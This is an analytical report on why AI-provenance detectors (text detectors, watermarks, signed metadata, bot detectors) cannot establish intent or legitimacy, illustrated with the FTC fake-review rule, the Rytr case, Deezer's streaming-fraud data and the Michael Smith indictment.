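# Why provenance classifiers cannot settle questions of intent or legitimacy

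## What provenance classifiers detect

A provenance classifier is any test that estimates whether artificial intelligence produced something, such as a text, song or photograph, or carried out an action, such as visiting a website. Teachers, publishers and online platforms use these tests, often to find out something the tests do not measure, such as whether somebody cheated.

Suppose a chatbot wrote a five-star review of an electric kettle for a shop's website, praising the quiet boil and the long cord. A good detector might well identify the review as AI-written. Whether that use of AI was allowed, and whether anyone was deceived or hurt, depends on who was using the chatbot. The same words could have come from a customer who had used the kettle every morning for a month and asked the chatbot to turn some notes into a tidy paragraph, or from a manufacturer that ordered two hundred such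 reviews under the names of invented customers.

US law separates these two cases by whether the reviewer exists and really used the product, not by whether AI wrote the review. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, bans the sale and purchase of fake reviews under its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The rule covers AI-generated reviews like any others but, as the law firm Mintz (2024) noted, has no requirements specific to AI. In their guidance, FTC staff add that ordinary consumers cannot be liable under the rule for what they write. They also list signs that should worry a business that pays for reviews, none of which an AI detector looks for: reviews that appear too soon after purchase, an unusual number in a very short time, and reviews of the wrong product.

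The rest of this report uses four terms with fixed meanings. *Intent* is what the person or organization behind an act knew and was trying to bring about. *Legitimacy* is whether the applicable rules, agreements and rights permitted the act. *Harm* is loss or injury that the act caused or was likely to cause, whatever the act's origin or purpose. *Authorization* is permission for a specific act from someone entitled to give it.

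An act can be honest, authorized and harmless without being legitimate. Suppose an employee of the kettle company owns the kettle and likes it. Her manager asks her to review it on the shop's site. She has a chatbot draft the review, agrees with every word, and posts it without mentioning where she works. Her intent is honest, and the company authorized the review. If the kettle is as good as she claims, buyers lose nothing. The review still isn't legitimate, because a company that asks insiders for reviews must have them disclose the connection. According to FTC staff, describing the product as "my company's" could be enough. Adding those two words would make the review permissible but barely change a detector's score. Harm can also occur without a breach, as when an honest one-star review costs the seller money. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency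 NIST, similarly describes much AI content as not inherently harmful and warns that authentic content can still mislead.

### Statistical detectors

A statistical detector analyzes only the finished work. Its developers typically collect human and AI examples, train a model on the differences, and choose a score above which work is flagged. Several early text detectors relied on perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a sequence of words is to a language model, and which tended to be lower for machine prose. But people also write predictable prose, especially in a second language or a technical field, as the mathematical scientist Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?*. He recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays. When the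 researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the essays looked more human to the detectors, and the rate fell to 11.6%.

A result is positive if the text resembles the detector's AI examples more than its human ones, and negative otherwise. Human writing usually gets a negative result, but output from an unfamiliar model or AI text that someone has reworked may get one too. A display reading "98% AI-generated" does not necessarily mean a 98% chance that AI wrote the text. Schnell notes that the number might instead be, for example, a rescaled model score or the estimated share of sentences that look machine-made.

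Definitions of AI text also differ. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) separates a document's prose from its ideas, so a person who retells a chatbot's plot in her own words has written human prose with AI ideas. Its benchmarks count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, and in the lightest version of one benchmark the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, applies its "AI-assisted" label only when editing passes a threshold, so two sound tests can disagree about the same lightly edited essay.

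### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that the AI provider plants in content while generating it. In public debate, people sometimes use the word for every method in this section, which *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) calls imprecise. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, from a range of likely ones. The provider tilts those draws slightly, in a way that readers don't notice but a matching detector can pick up later. The detector reports a p-value, which is the probability of seeing such a pattern if the generator had used no watermark. A smaller p-value is stronger evidence of a watermark.

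A watermark can be stronger when the generator has more freedom in what it produces, according to Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*. Images and audio allow plenty of freedom. Prose allows less, and computer code less still, because often only a few continuations will work. Since the provider controls both embedding and detection, it can often guarantee a low rate of false alarms, which the builder of a statistical detector can't easily do.

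Text watermarks spread quickly in 2026. According to the magazine Information Age, European Union rules that took effect on 2 August require providers to make generated text detectable, unless it is very short. Anthropic chose a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark for its Claude models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set out its own plan in October. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations."

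A positive result means that at least some of the content passed through a system that applies the detected mark, but not that the system composed it. Stan (2026) reported in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark also appears on text the model only proofread, a use that the EU's AI Act exempts. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), the mark doesn't encode the customer's identity, the prompt or the conversation.

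A negative result means that the detector did not find the one pattern it looks for. It does not indicate that a human wrote the text, as Southern (2026) noted in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* when Anthropic announced its plans. The text may come from another company's model or from an unmarked model that somebody runs at home. It may also be older than the watermarking scheme or too short to hold a readable pattern. OpenAI's own tests showed that ordinary editing can weaken the mark, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. Susser and colleagues would rather use watermarks the way epidemiologists use wastewater, to estimate how much synthetic material passes through a platform, than to classify individual items.

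### Signed metadata

The other kind of mark is a record attached to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. Under this standard, the software that makes or edits an image attaches and cryptographically signs a manifest that records which tool made the file, when, and what changed afterwards.

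*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes how a validator checks a file's provenance. The validator first looks for a signed manifest. It then confirms that the signature is valid and that the signer is on a list of trusted parties. Finally, it calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's exact contents, and compares it with the hash in the manifest. If the file has changed since it was signed, the two won't match.

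A positive result means that the file is unchanged since a recognized party signed it. How far to believe the signed statements depends on how much one trusts the signer and the security of the signing device. Schnell adds that a valid signature does not show that the recorded history is complete. A positive result doesn't necessarily indicate AI, since camera makers use the same standard to vouch for photographs. Even an accurate entry can mislead. If a photographer erases a lamp-post with an AI tool, the record truthfully lists AI editing, but a viewer who sees only "AI modified" can't tell whether the photographer removed a lamp-post or swapped a face.

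A negative result can be a mismatched hash, which shows that something changed after signing, or a missing manifest, which gives the examiner almost no information. Uploads, screenshots and format conversions routinely remove metadata, and many image generators never attach any. For this reason, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) promises no definitive conclusion when the company's public checking tool finds no mark. Susser and colleagues observe that a missing record would be meaningful only if everyone attached provenance records to everything, including human work.

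People can remove or forge both watermarks and signed metadata, so neither their presence nor their absence is fully conclusive. OpenAI also cautions users that its checking tool "does not identify who created the content or why it was created," a limit that applies even when the mark is genuine and intact.

### Detectors of automated traffic

Websites make a similar judgment about visits. A traffic detector examines the name that the visiting software declares, its network address, the speed and regularity of the clicks, technical details of the browser, and sometimes the response to a puzzle. A positive result means that the visitor was probably software rather than a person. That software might be an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions such as browsing or buying for a person or organization. It might also be a search engine's crawler or a short script that checks train times.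 The result doesn't show which of these it was, or whether a paying customer sent it.

A negative result means that the visit looked like a person's. Most such visits may well come from people, but an agent that uses an ordinary browser at an ordinary pace can look much the same. Some agents announce themselves, but as with a missing watermark, the absence of an announcement rules out only the agents built to make one.

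### What a flag is worth

A detector that gives a yes-or-no answer has a sensitivity, which is the share of AI-generated items it flags, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of human-made items it flags by mistake. To work out how likely it is that AI wrote a particular flagged text, a reader needs both numbers and the base rate, which is the share of AI text in the whole population, flagged or not.

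The likelihood ratio joins them up. It is the number of times more often a signal appears among the cases sought than among the others, here sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 10% of texts are AI-written, and that a detector flags 95% of those and 1% of human-written texts. Among 1,000 texts, it would flag 95 of the 100 AI-written ones and 9 of the 900 human-written ones. So 95 of the 104 flagged texts, or about 91%, would be AI-written.

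The result swings widely with the inputs. This table keeps sensitivity at 95% and gives the chance that a flagged text is AI-written:

| Base rate of AI text | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 99% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 24% | 86% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The 24% row represents the open web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% for the best-connected sites and 27.5% for the least connected, so the base rate varies within the web.

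The same arithmetic shows that a missing watermark is weak evidence of human authorship. If a tool can read a watermark in 40% of the AI texts in circulation, it finds none in the other 60% or in practically all human text. The likelihood ratio of "no mark" is therefore about 0.6, which lowers a 10% probability that a text is AI-generated to roughly 6%.

A likelihood ratio also applies to only one question. The figure of 95 is for whether AI wrote the kettle review. Judging whether the review is fake requires a different ratio, which even a perfect AI detector does not supply.

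### Accuracy in 2026

Detection now works very well on long English texts written entirely by humans or entirely by machines. Desai and colleagues tested general-purpose AI models and trained detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 datasets. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English documents written by humans, Pangram flagged none and Carbon flagged one. One co-author works at Pangram Labs, but the main finding, that general-purpose models now match Pangram, does little to promote the company's product.

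These results depend on the test conditions. Documents in the collection averaged 751 words, far longer than most product reviews. In a smaller sample of texts that expressed human ideas in AI prose, the leading closed models classified the prose correctly only 77% to 81% of the time. New material was also harder to classify. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 newly published news articles that Pangram had judged human, though some of those flags may be correct, since nobody could verify who wrote the articles.

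Mixed authorship also causes problems outside the benchmarks. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested for false positives by running two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely labeled those essays simply "AI". Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI use produced more false positives, and for GPTZero they rose tenfold when the required confidence was also lowered. An admissions office that treats "mixed" as proof of AI use should therefore expect a much higher false positive rate than the vendor advertises.

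A text's language can make a detector useless. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports tests of freely downloadable detectors on Kazakh, in which one detector flagged 81.4% of human passages. Even if that detector had caught every machine text, its likelihood ratio could not exceed 1.23, so a flag would raise a 10% prior probability of machine authorship to 12% at most. The actual ratio was probably lower, because the detector tended to score human passages as more machine-like than machine ones.

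Young and colleagues put the accuracy of proprietary image and video detectors at around 95% or better when the content comes from a known generator and nobody is trying to fool the detector. They say off-the-shelf image detectors are significantly worse, and cite research that found precision below 70% on difficult test sets, meaning that more than three in ten flags were wrong. They also worry that as detectors become more reliable, people will trust them more, and each error will do more damage.

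## Why AI origin does not reveal purpose

Suppose engineers removed every source of error described so far. Their detector would flag everything that involved AI and nothing else, in any language and at any length. A shop that ran it on its kettle reviews would learn which ones a chatbot had written, but not which ones were fake.

How far the flag helps with that question depends on how honest and dishonest people use AI. For simplicity, treat every case as either harmful or legitimate, although the kettle company's employee showed that the two can come apart. The likelihood ratio for harm is then

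P(AI | harmful) / P(AI | legitimate)

The top line is the share of harmful cases that involve AI, and the bottom line is the share of legitimate cases that do. Neither share depends on the detector's accuracy.

In an invented example, a platform has 1,000 accounts, 100 of them abusive, and 80% of the abusive accounts and 60% of the honest ones use AI. A perfect detector of AI use would flag 80 abusive accounts and 540 honest ones, so a flagged account would have an 80 in 620 chance of being abusive, or about 13%, compared with 10% before the flag. If the platform closed every flagged account, it would remove 540 honest users and keep 20 abusers.

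Perfecting the detector would also have made little difference. The chance would have been 12.90% with a perfect detector and 12.85% with one that had a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, if its errors were equally common on honest and abusive accounts.

The ratio also cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of honest accounts that use AI. The next table shows the most we could learn from a perfect flag on this platform if every abuser used AI.

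| Honest accounts that use AI | Highest possible ratio | Highest chance that a flagged account is abusive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 69% |
| 20% | 5 | 36% |
| 60% | 1.67 | 16% |
| 90% | 1.11 | 11% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

AI origin can be a useful clue to abuse while few honest people use AI, but it becomes less useful as more of them do. If abusers mostly paste in old human-written reviews while honest customers ask a chatbot for help, a review flagged as AI-written is less likely to be abusive than an unflagged one.

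### A limit on any test of the item alone

A shop might want a tool that checks the wording of a text for signs of dishonesty, regardless of who or what wrote it. Such a tool may do better than an AI detector, but it also has a limit, which can be proved in a few lines.

Let L be the probability distribution of texts from legitimate uses. It gives, for each possible text, the probability that a legitimate use would produce it. Let M be the same for illegitimate uses. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that L and M give to any one set of texts, A:

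TV(L, M) = max over A of |M(A) − L(A)| = ½ Σ |M(x) − L(x)|

The sum runs over every possible text x. The distance is 0 if both uses produce each text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

Any yes-or-no test flags some set of texts. Call that set A. The test's true-positive rate, meaning here the share of illegitimate texts that it flags, is M(A), and its false-positive rate is L(A). Therefore

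true-positive rate − false-positive rate = M(A) − L(A) ≤ TV(L, M)

because the distance is, by definition, the largest gap that any set can produce. Adding chance doesn't help, since a test that flips a coin over doubtful texts only averages the results of tests that don't. The limit applies equally to a language model, a forensic linguist and a tool that nobody has invented yet.

A toy example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that kettle reviews come in only three sorts:

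| Review | Real customers | Invented customers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific detail about the kettle | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| General praise | 49% | 60% | +11 points |
| Leftover placeholder, such as "insert product name" | 1% | 10% | +9 points |

The absolute differences add up to 40 points, and half of that gives a distance of 20 points. A test reaches this limit by flagging general praise and placeholders. It then flags 70% of the fake reviews and 50% of the real ones.

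The bound limits the difference between the two rates, but not their ratio. A shop that flagged only placeholders would have a likelihood ratio of 10, which is decent evidence, but it would miss nine fakes in ten. The wording can therefore expose a careless fraud, but it isn't much use against the rest. When the distance is zero, every test flags both groups at the same rate, so its result doesn't change the odds.

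The solution is to use more than the text, such as purchase records and posting times. L and M then become distributions over these fuller records, and the distance between them can grow. It can't shrink, because any test that uses only the text is still available. One database column showing who bought a kettle could easily help more than any improvement in analyzing the reviews.

### One review, two reviewers

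The FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr, an AI writing service, includes a useful example. A user typed "this product" as the name and "dog shampoo" as the title. Rytr returned a short review in the voice of a thrilled dog owner whose dog smelled better than ever, shed less and had a shinier coat.

Suppose two people post this review without changing a word. One has washed her spaniel with the shampoo for six weeks and noticed everything the review describes. She hates writing, so she was glad of the draft. The other has never bought the shampoo and has no dog. He runs a business that sells reviews, and he posts this one under the name of an invented customer.

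The perfect detector correctly classifies the text as AI-generated both times. If these two people represent the legitimate and illegitimate uses, L and M put all their probability on the same text, and the total variation distance between them is zero. Rytr's logs wouldn't distinguish the two people either, because both typed the same few words, but an order number for the shampoo probably would.

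The FTC's fake-review rule, which took effect on 21 October 2024, bars businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether the reviewer used the product, or what the reviewer's experience was. The review seller misrepresents all three, while the spaniel's owner misrepresents none.

If the spaniel instead sheds as much as ever, the owner's review is false, though its text is unchanged. As an ordinary consumer, she still doesn't break the rule. A company that paid her for the review might, if it knew or should have known that she was misdescribing her experience. To obtain civil penalties, which could reach $51,744 per violation when the FTC issued the rule, the agency must meet a stricter standard by showing that the company actually knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances fairly imply such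 knowledge. The review contains no record of what the company knew when it paid for it.

The rule's drafting history shows that even using an artificial speaker is not a breach in itself. The proposed version prohibited reviews and testimonials by someone who does not exist. Two trade associations objected that this would cover harmless speech such as satire, and the FTC recognized that it might also cover virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters that some brands use on social media. The FTC then added the requirement of a material misrepresentation. FTC staff likewise describe no blanket ban in their guidance on AI avatars. They say that having a celebrity's avatar praise a product without the celebrity's permission would break the rule if reasonable consumers would believe the endorsement was real. The same video could be lawful if the celebrity had given permission.

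### The Rytr order

The case against Rytr is close to a real-life test of a perfect detector, because the reviews were known to come from an AI tool. The company's records also showed how many reviews each subscriber had generated, but not what subscribers did with them.

Rytr had offered "Testimonial & Review" as one of its 43 kinds of writing since April 2021, and sold unlimited output for $29 a month. According to the FTC, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One subscriber produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

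The FTC published its complaint against Rytr on 25 September 2024. It argued that the company's tool filled reviews with material details that the user had never supplied and that would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them. From this and the volume of reviews, it concluded that the function had little or no legitimate use. In a letter to a member of the public, the FTC wrote that the reviews would be fake if someone posted them. Rytr settled, and on 16 December 2024 the FTC approved an order that banned the company from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose.

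The commissioners had approved the fake-review rule 5–0 that August, but they split 3–2 over Rytr, according to *The Growing AI Conundrum* by the advertising watchdog Truth in Advertising. Ferguson (2024), one of the two dissenters, objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that his colleagues had not identified a single published Rytr review, let alone a deceptive one. A customer, he argued, could use the tool for a first draft and remove anything wrong. If possible misuse were enough, he wrote, the makers of pencils and printers would be liable too. He compared the tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the US Supreme Court ruled did not breach copyright because it had substantial lawful uses.

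Ferguson accepted that a supplier is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the product to deceive. His example was a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark to another firm, knew that the firm was using the name to mislead buyers, and did nothing. He also conceded that he might have backed the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use. The disagreement was therefore largely about what share of the tool's output people used honestly, which neither side had measured.

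A year later, with Ferguson now chairman, the FTC set the order aside by a 2–0 vote on 22 December 2025. The *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* went through the recognized grounds for holding a supplier responsible for its customers' deception. Rytr had not distributed deceptive marketing material, and its product was not inherently deceptive. Although the company's records showed subscribers generating thousands of reviews, the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known of any unlawful use, or even that anyone had published the reviews. A separate charge of unfair practice failed because the original Commission had not adequately shown that consumers were likely to suffer substantial injury.

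This reasoning deserves some caution because the reversal followed a change of commissioners and a White House plan that called for the agency to review old orders for burdens on AI innovation. No court tested either position, since Rytr consented to both the order and its removal. The FTC also said it had acknowledged in the complaint that the tool had honest uses, such as producing an editable first draft, but the paragraph it cited describes only how quickly and easily the tool produces convincing reviews.

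The volume figures are also harder to dismiss than the comparison with pencils implies, because no one could hire movers often enough to write 83,000 genuine reviews of them. But the number and subject of the reviews make that subscriber suspicious, and would do so even if copywriters had typed them. AI origin could not help to pick this subscriber out, because everything Rytr generated came from AI, so the likelihood ratio among its customers was exactly 1. To go further, an investigator would have had to look for the texts on review sites, find out who posted them, and ask whether those people had ever hired the movers.

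On the day the FTC released Rytr from the order, its *Warning Letter* (2025) reminded recipients that the rule prohibits reviews that misrepresent a reviewer's experience. The letter went to ten companies, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates (December 22-26, 2025)* (2026). An analysis by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), interprets the two steps as a move from policing the technology to policing the publication of fake reviews.

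### When origin carries weight

AI origin is legally irrelevant for consumer reviews, since a prosecutor could prove every element of a violation without mentioning AI. In other settings, using AI breaks no rule but correlates with abuse, as the streaming service Deezer has found with AI-generated songs and faked listening. Sometimes using AI is itself the violation, as it is for peer reviewers at machine learning conferences that have banned it.

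Which of these applies depends as much on the question as on the material. The FTC noted that AI lets bad actors produce realistic fake reviews quickly and cheaply. A shop might therefore find that AI text correlates with fraud on its own site, even though a review's legality doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Under an outright ban on AI, no permitted case involves AI, so the denominator of the ratio is zero and a flag from an error-free classifier proves that somebody used AI where the rule forbade it. Whoever enforces the ban must still show that it covered this person and this task and, if the penalty depends on intent, that the person knew about it. If the rule makes an exception for proofreading, some permitted texts will carry Claude's watermark, and a flag alone will no longer prove a violation.

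Where AI use is merely correlated with abuse, a strong correlation is still worth acting on. Suppose that 80% of abusive accounts but only 5% of honest ones use AI. On a platform with 1,000 accounts, 100 of them abusive, a perfect AI detector flags 125, of which 80 are abusive. A moderator who starts with those 125 will find most of the abusive accounts after reviewing an eighth of the total. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) criticizes labeling individual works by origin but agrees that watermarks are suited to finding bot networks and spam, where the aim is to detect automated activity on a large scale.

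Still, 45 of the 125 accounts are honest, so the flag can justify a closer look but not a ban. The moderator has to establish abuse in each account from evidence such as payments or coordinated posting. The correlation also needs regular checking, since honest users adopt AI and abusers who notice the pattern can go back to human writers. A platform that investigates only flagged accounts won't notice either change, because all the abuse it finds will be among AI users. It should also investigate a random sample of unflagged accounts.

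Another objection is that origin is sometimes the thing in dispute. If a novelist swears that she wrote every sentence without AI, a perfect detector can prove her wrong, which information about her sales could not do. It is less certain that she lied, since she may have accepted suggestions from a grammar tool without thinking of it as AI. A publisher that wants its advance back would also have to show that she had promised not to use such tools.

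Germani and Spitale discuss *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian author Andrea Colamedici published under the name Jianwei Xun. He later explained that he had combined his own writing with passages from ChatGPT and Claude. A good enough detector could have shown that a human didn't write all of it, but not that Colamedici meant the book as a philosophical experiment, or that Xun was an invention, which would have been just as true if Colamedici had written every word himself.

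Detection can also rebut a false claim that something is synthetic. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own public speech as a deepfake, according to anlen and Wojciak in *TRIED*. Experts working with the human rights organization WITNESS confirmed that the video was authentic, though they found this hard to document because proving that nobody manipulated a recording is harder than finding signs that somebody did. Their analysis established where the video came from, but it was left to reporters to find out why the candidate had disowned it and whether what he said in the speech was true.

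## AI songs and fake listeners on streaming services

The French streaming service Deezer tests separately whether a person made a song and whether anyone is really listening to it. Its figures therefore give a rare measurement of how much AI origin reveals about fraud.

### How fake plays take money from musicians

Subscription services generally set aside a percentage of their revenue for the people who write and record music, according to the indictment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). Each song earns part of that pool in proportion to its share of all streams, so services do not usually pay a fixed price per play.

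Suppose a streaming service divides $1 million among the 200 million streams it counts in a month, so each stream earns half a cent. If bots produced 16 million of those streams, or 8%, the owners of the songs they played collect $80,000. A singer with 1.84 million real plays receives $9,200. Without the bots she would have received $10,000, because the service would have divided the same $1 million among 184 million streams. The service pays out $1 million either way, so the loss falls on the other musicians.

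Fake plays also skew a service's recommendations, as McEvoy (2025) points out in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*. They distort the listening data that artists use to plan tours as well.

The rules against fake streams concern how plays are generated. One distributor, a company that delivers musicians' songs to streaming services, defined manipulation in its terms as artificially creating, "by human or non-human means," plays that do not represent real listening by genuine consumers. A roomful of people paid to press play would break that rule, but someone who plays an AI song because she likes it would not.

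### Deezer's two tests

Deezer has run its AI detector since January 2025. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the tool looks for traces that music generators leave in the audio, which are usually inaudible and rarely appear in real recordings. Each generator leaves its own traces, so the tool can often name the one that made the song. Deezer tags only fully AI-generated music, so it doesn't tag, for example, a human singer with an AI backing track.

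Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 uploads of each kind, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 9 human ones. These are Deezer's own figures for a tool it sells, and a new generator might well cause more errors, but the rates are close to those of the perfect detector imagined in the previous section. People are far worse at recognizing AI music. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people could not tell AI songs from a real one in a blind test.

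The other test examines how accounts behave. Deezer's royalties director told McEvoy that the company has used AI since 2017 to find fraudulent user behavior and suspicious content. When Deezer detects manipulation of any kind, it excludes the streams from royalty payments, whether or not the song was AI-generated.

AI uploads to Deezer have grown quickly. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) puts their share of all uploads at roughly 10% when Deezer started counting. The later figures in this table come from McEvoy, Deezer's statements (2025, 2026) and, for April 2026, the law firm Venable (2026).

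| Month | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of daily uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | not given | about 10% |
| April 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% |
| January 2026 | about 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

Listening has not kept pace, and fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalog. If the rate was 85% all year, genuine plays of AI music made up less than half a percent of all streams on the service.

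### What the figures imply

Take the middle of the 1–3% range and imagine 10,000 streams. Deezer's percentages then give:

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tracks | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Other tracks | 630 | 9,170 | 9,800 |
| All tracks | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

AI tracks receive 170 of the 800 fraudulent streams, but only 30 of the 9,200 genuine ones. The likelihood ratio of the AI tag for fraud is therefore

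(170 / 800) ÷ (30 / 9,200) ≈ 65

This is a very strong signal. It raises the chance that a stream is fraudulent from 8% to 85%. The ratio would be the same if AI tracks had 1% or 3% of streams, because it depends only on the two fraud rates:

(0.85 / 0.15) ÷ (0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 65

The share of fraud that involves AI tracks depends on their share of all streams. If AI tracks make up 1% of streams, they account for 85 of the 800 fraudulent streams, or about 11%. At 3%, they account for 255, or about 32%. So at least two-thirds of the fraud Deezer found was on music without an AI tag. A service that relied on the tag to find fraud would miss all of that fraud.

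The AI tag is strong evidence of fraud but, like the leftover placeholders in fake kettle reviews, it misses most of it. Other music gets at least 97% of the streams, and 6% or 7% of those are fraudulent.

The ratio of 65 is probably too high as an average, however. Deezer said in January that the fraudulent share of AI streams reached 85% "depending on the month," while the 8% covers all of 2025. If the share fell to 50% in some months and the 8% stayed the same, the ratio for those months would drop to 11.5, and AI tracks would account for about 6–19% of fraud.

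Deezer's policy also pushes the ratio up. The company keeps AI tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, which Deezer says drastically limits how many listeners they reach. This reduces genuine plays but not fake ones, because operators choose what their bots play. If the policy has cut genuine listening to AI tracks by two-thirds, then without it the 30 genuine streams in the table would be 90, the fraudulent share of AI streams would be 65%, and the ratio would be about 22.

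Some evidence suggests that people listen to AI music on other streaming services. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. This doesn't show how much of their listening was AI music. But the AI tag may well be a poorer guide to fraud on a service that recommends such tracks than it is on Deezer.

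The two tests may also overlap. If Deezer's fraud system counts an AI tag as evidence that a stream is fraudulent, some of the correlation comes from the system's design, and the ratio overstates how much the tag would help an independent investigation.

Deezer goes beyond its data when it says that the primary purpose of uploading AI tracks is evidently fraud. The 85% figure is a share of streams. If bots play one AI song 850 times and nine other AI songs, all by hobbyists, get 150 real plays in total, then 85% of the streams are fraudulent but only one upload in ten is. Fraudsters do upload in bulk, so the share of fraudulent uploads may be high, but Deezer would need to count tracks or uploaders to establish it.

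### United States v. Michael Smith

Michael Smith's case shows how such a fraud works. The account below follows the prosecution's allegations in the indictment. Smith later pleaded guilty to one of the three charges.

From about 2017, Smith bought email addresses in bulk, often in invented names, and used them to open accounts on services such as Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. He usually chose family plans, which cost less per user. In one email he told a helper to invent names and addresses, keep them consistent within each family, and make sure everyone was over 18.

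Smith used a firm that issued corporate debit cards so that each account or family would appear to have its own means of payment. He gave the firm dozens of false names, claiming they belonged to his employees. Between about 2020 and 2023, he loaded $1.3 million of royalties onto these cards to buy more accounts. He ran the bots on rented cloud computers and used private network connections to hide that he was operating all of them from his home.

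In October 2017 Smith emailed himself the business plan. He had 52 cloud accounts with 20 bots on each, or 1,040 bots. Each could play about 636 songs a day:

1,040 × 636 = 661,440 streams a day

At half a cent per stream, that came to $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Each bot would have had to start a new song every 2 minutes and 16 seconds, day and night. In a 30-day month, it would have drawn about $95 from the royalty pool, far more than its subscription fee added.

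Smith's scheme began before he used any AI music. He was a musician with a small catalog, and early on he used songs belonging to a music publicist. He later tried to sell fake streams to other musicians for a fee or a share of the royalties. In March 2018 a distributor warned him that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern of streaming abuse. He started streaming AI-generated songs about seven months later.

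Smith did not have enough songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to a partner in 2019. If 100 songs shared 661,440 plays a day, each would get more than 6,600, which is conspicuous for unknown music. Spread over 200,000 songs, the same plays would come to about three each.

Under a February 2019 agreement, an AI music company would supply Smith with 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month, and he would pay it $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. At the minimum payment, a song could cost as little as 20 cents. The company's head called the product "instant music." The files arrived with random strings of letters and numbers for names, so Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artists, such as the song "Zygotic Washstands" and the artist "Calm Baseball."

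By June 2019 Smith reported earning about $110,000 a month, not much more than the $99,216 he had projected in 2017. AI helped him mainly by supplying enough songs to keep the plays on each one low, which let him continue for years. In 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties.

An AI detector would have missed the start of this scheme, and would not have established the fraud later, since people are free to listen to AI songs. The evidence of fraud is in the invented families, the debit cards and the accounts that streamed around the clock, none of which depends on how Smith obtained the music. Streaming fraud can also involve a catalog so small that it hardly requires an AI generator. In Denmark, a court convicted a man in 2024 of data fraud and copyright infringement for using bots on 689 tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud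 man who pocketed $8m*.

Even proof that bots played a song would not show who sent them. When a streaming service accused Smith in 2019, he denied doing anything to inflate his streams and said he had worked with promotion companies that claimed to be legitimate. Another musician might have been telling the truth, since a promoter can buy fake plays without telling the client. Smith's emails ruled this out because they showed that he had calculated the bots' earnings himself and asked his partners to make the bots undetectable.

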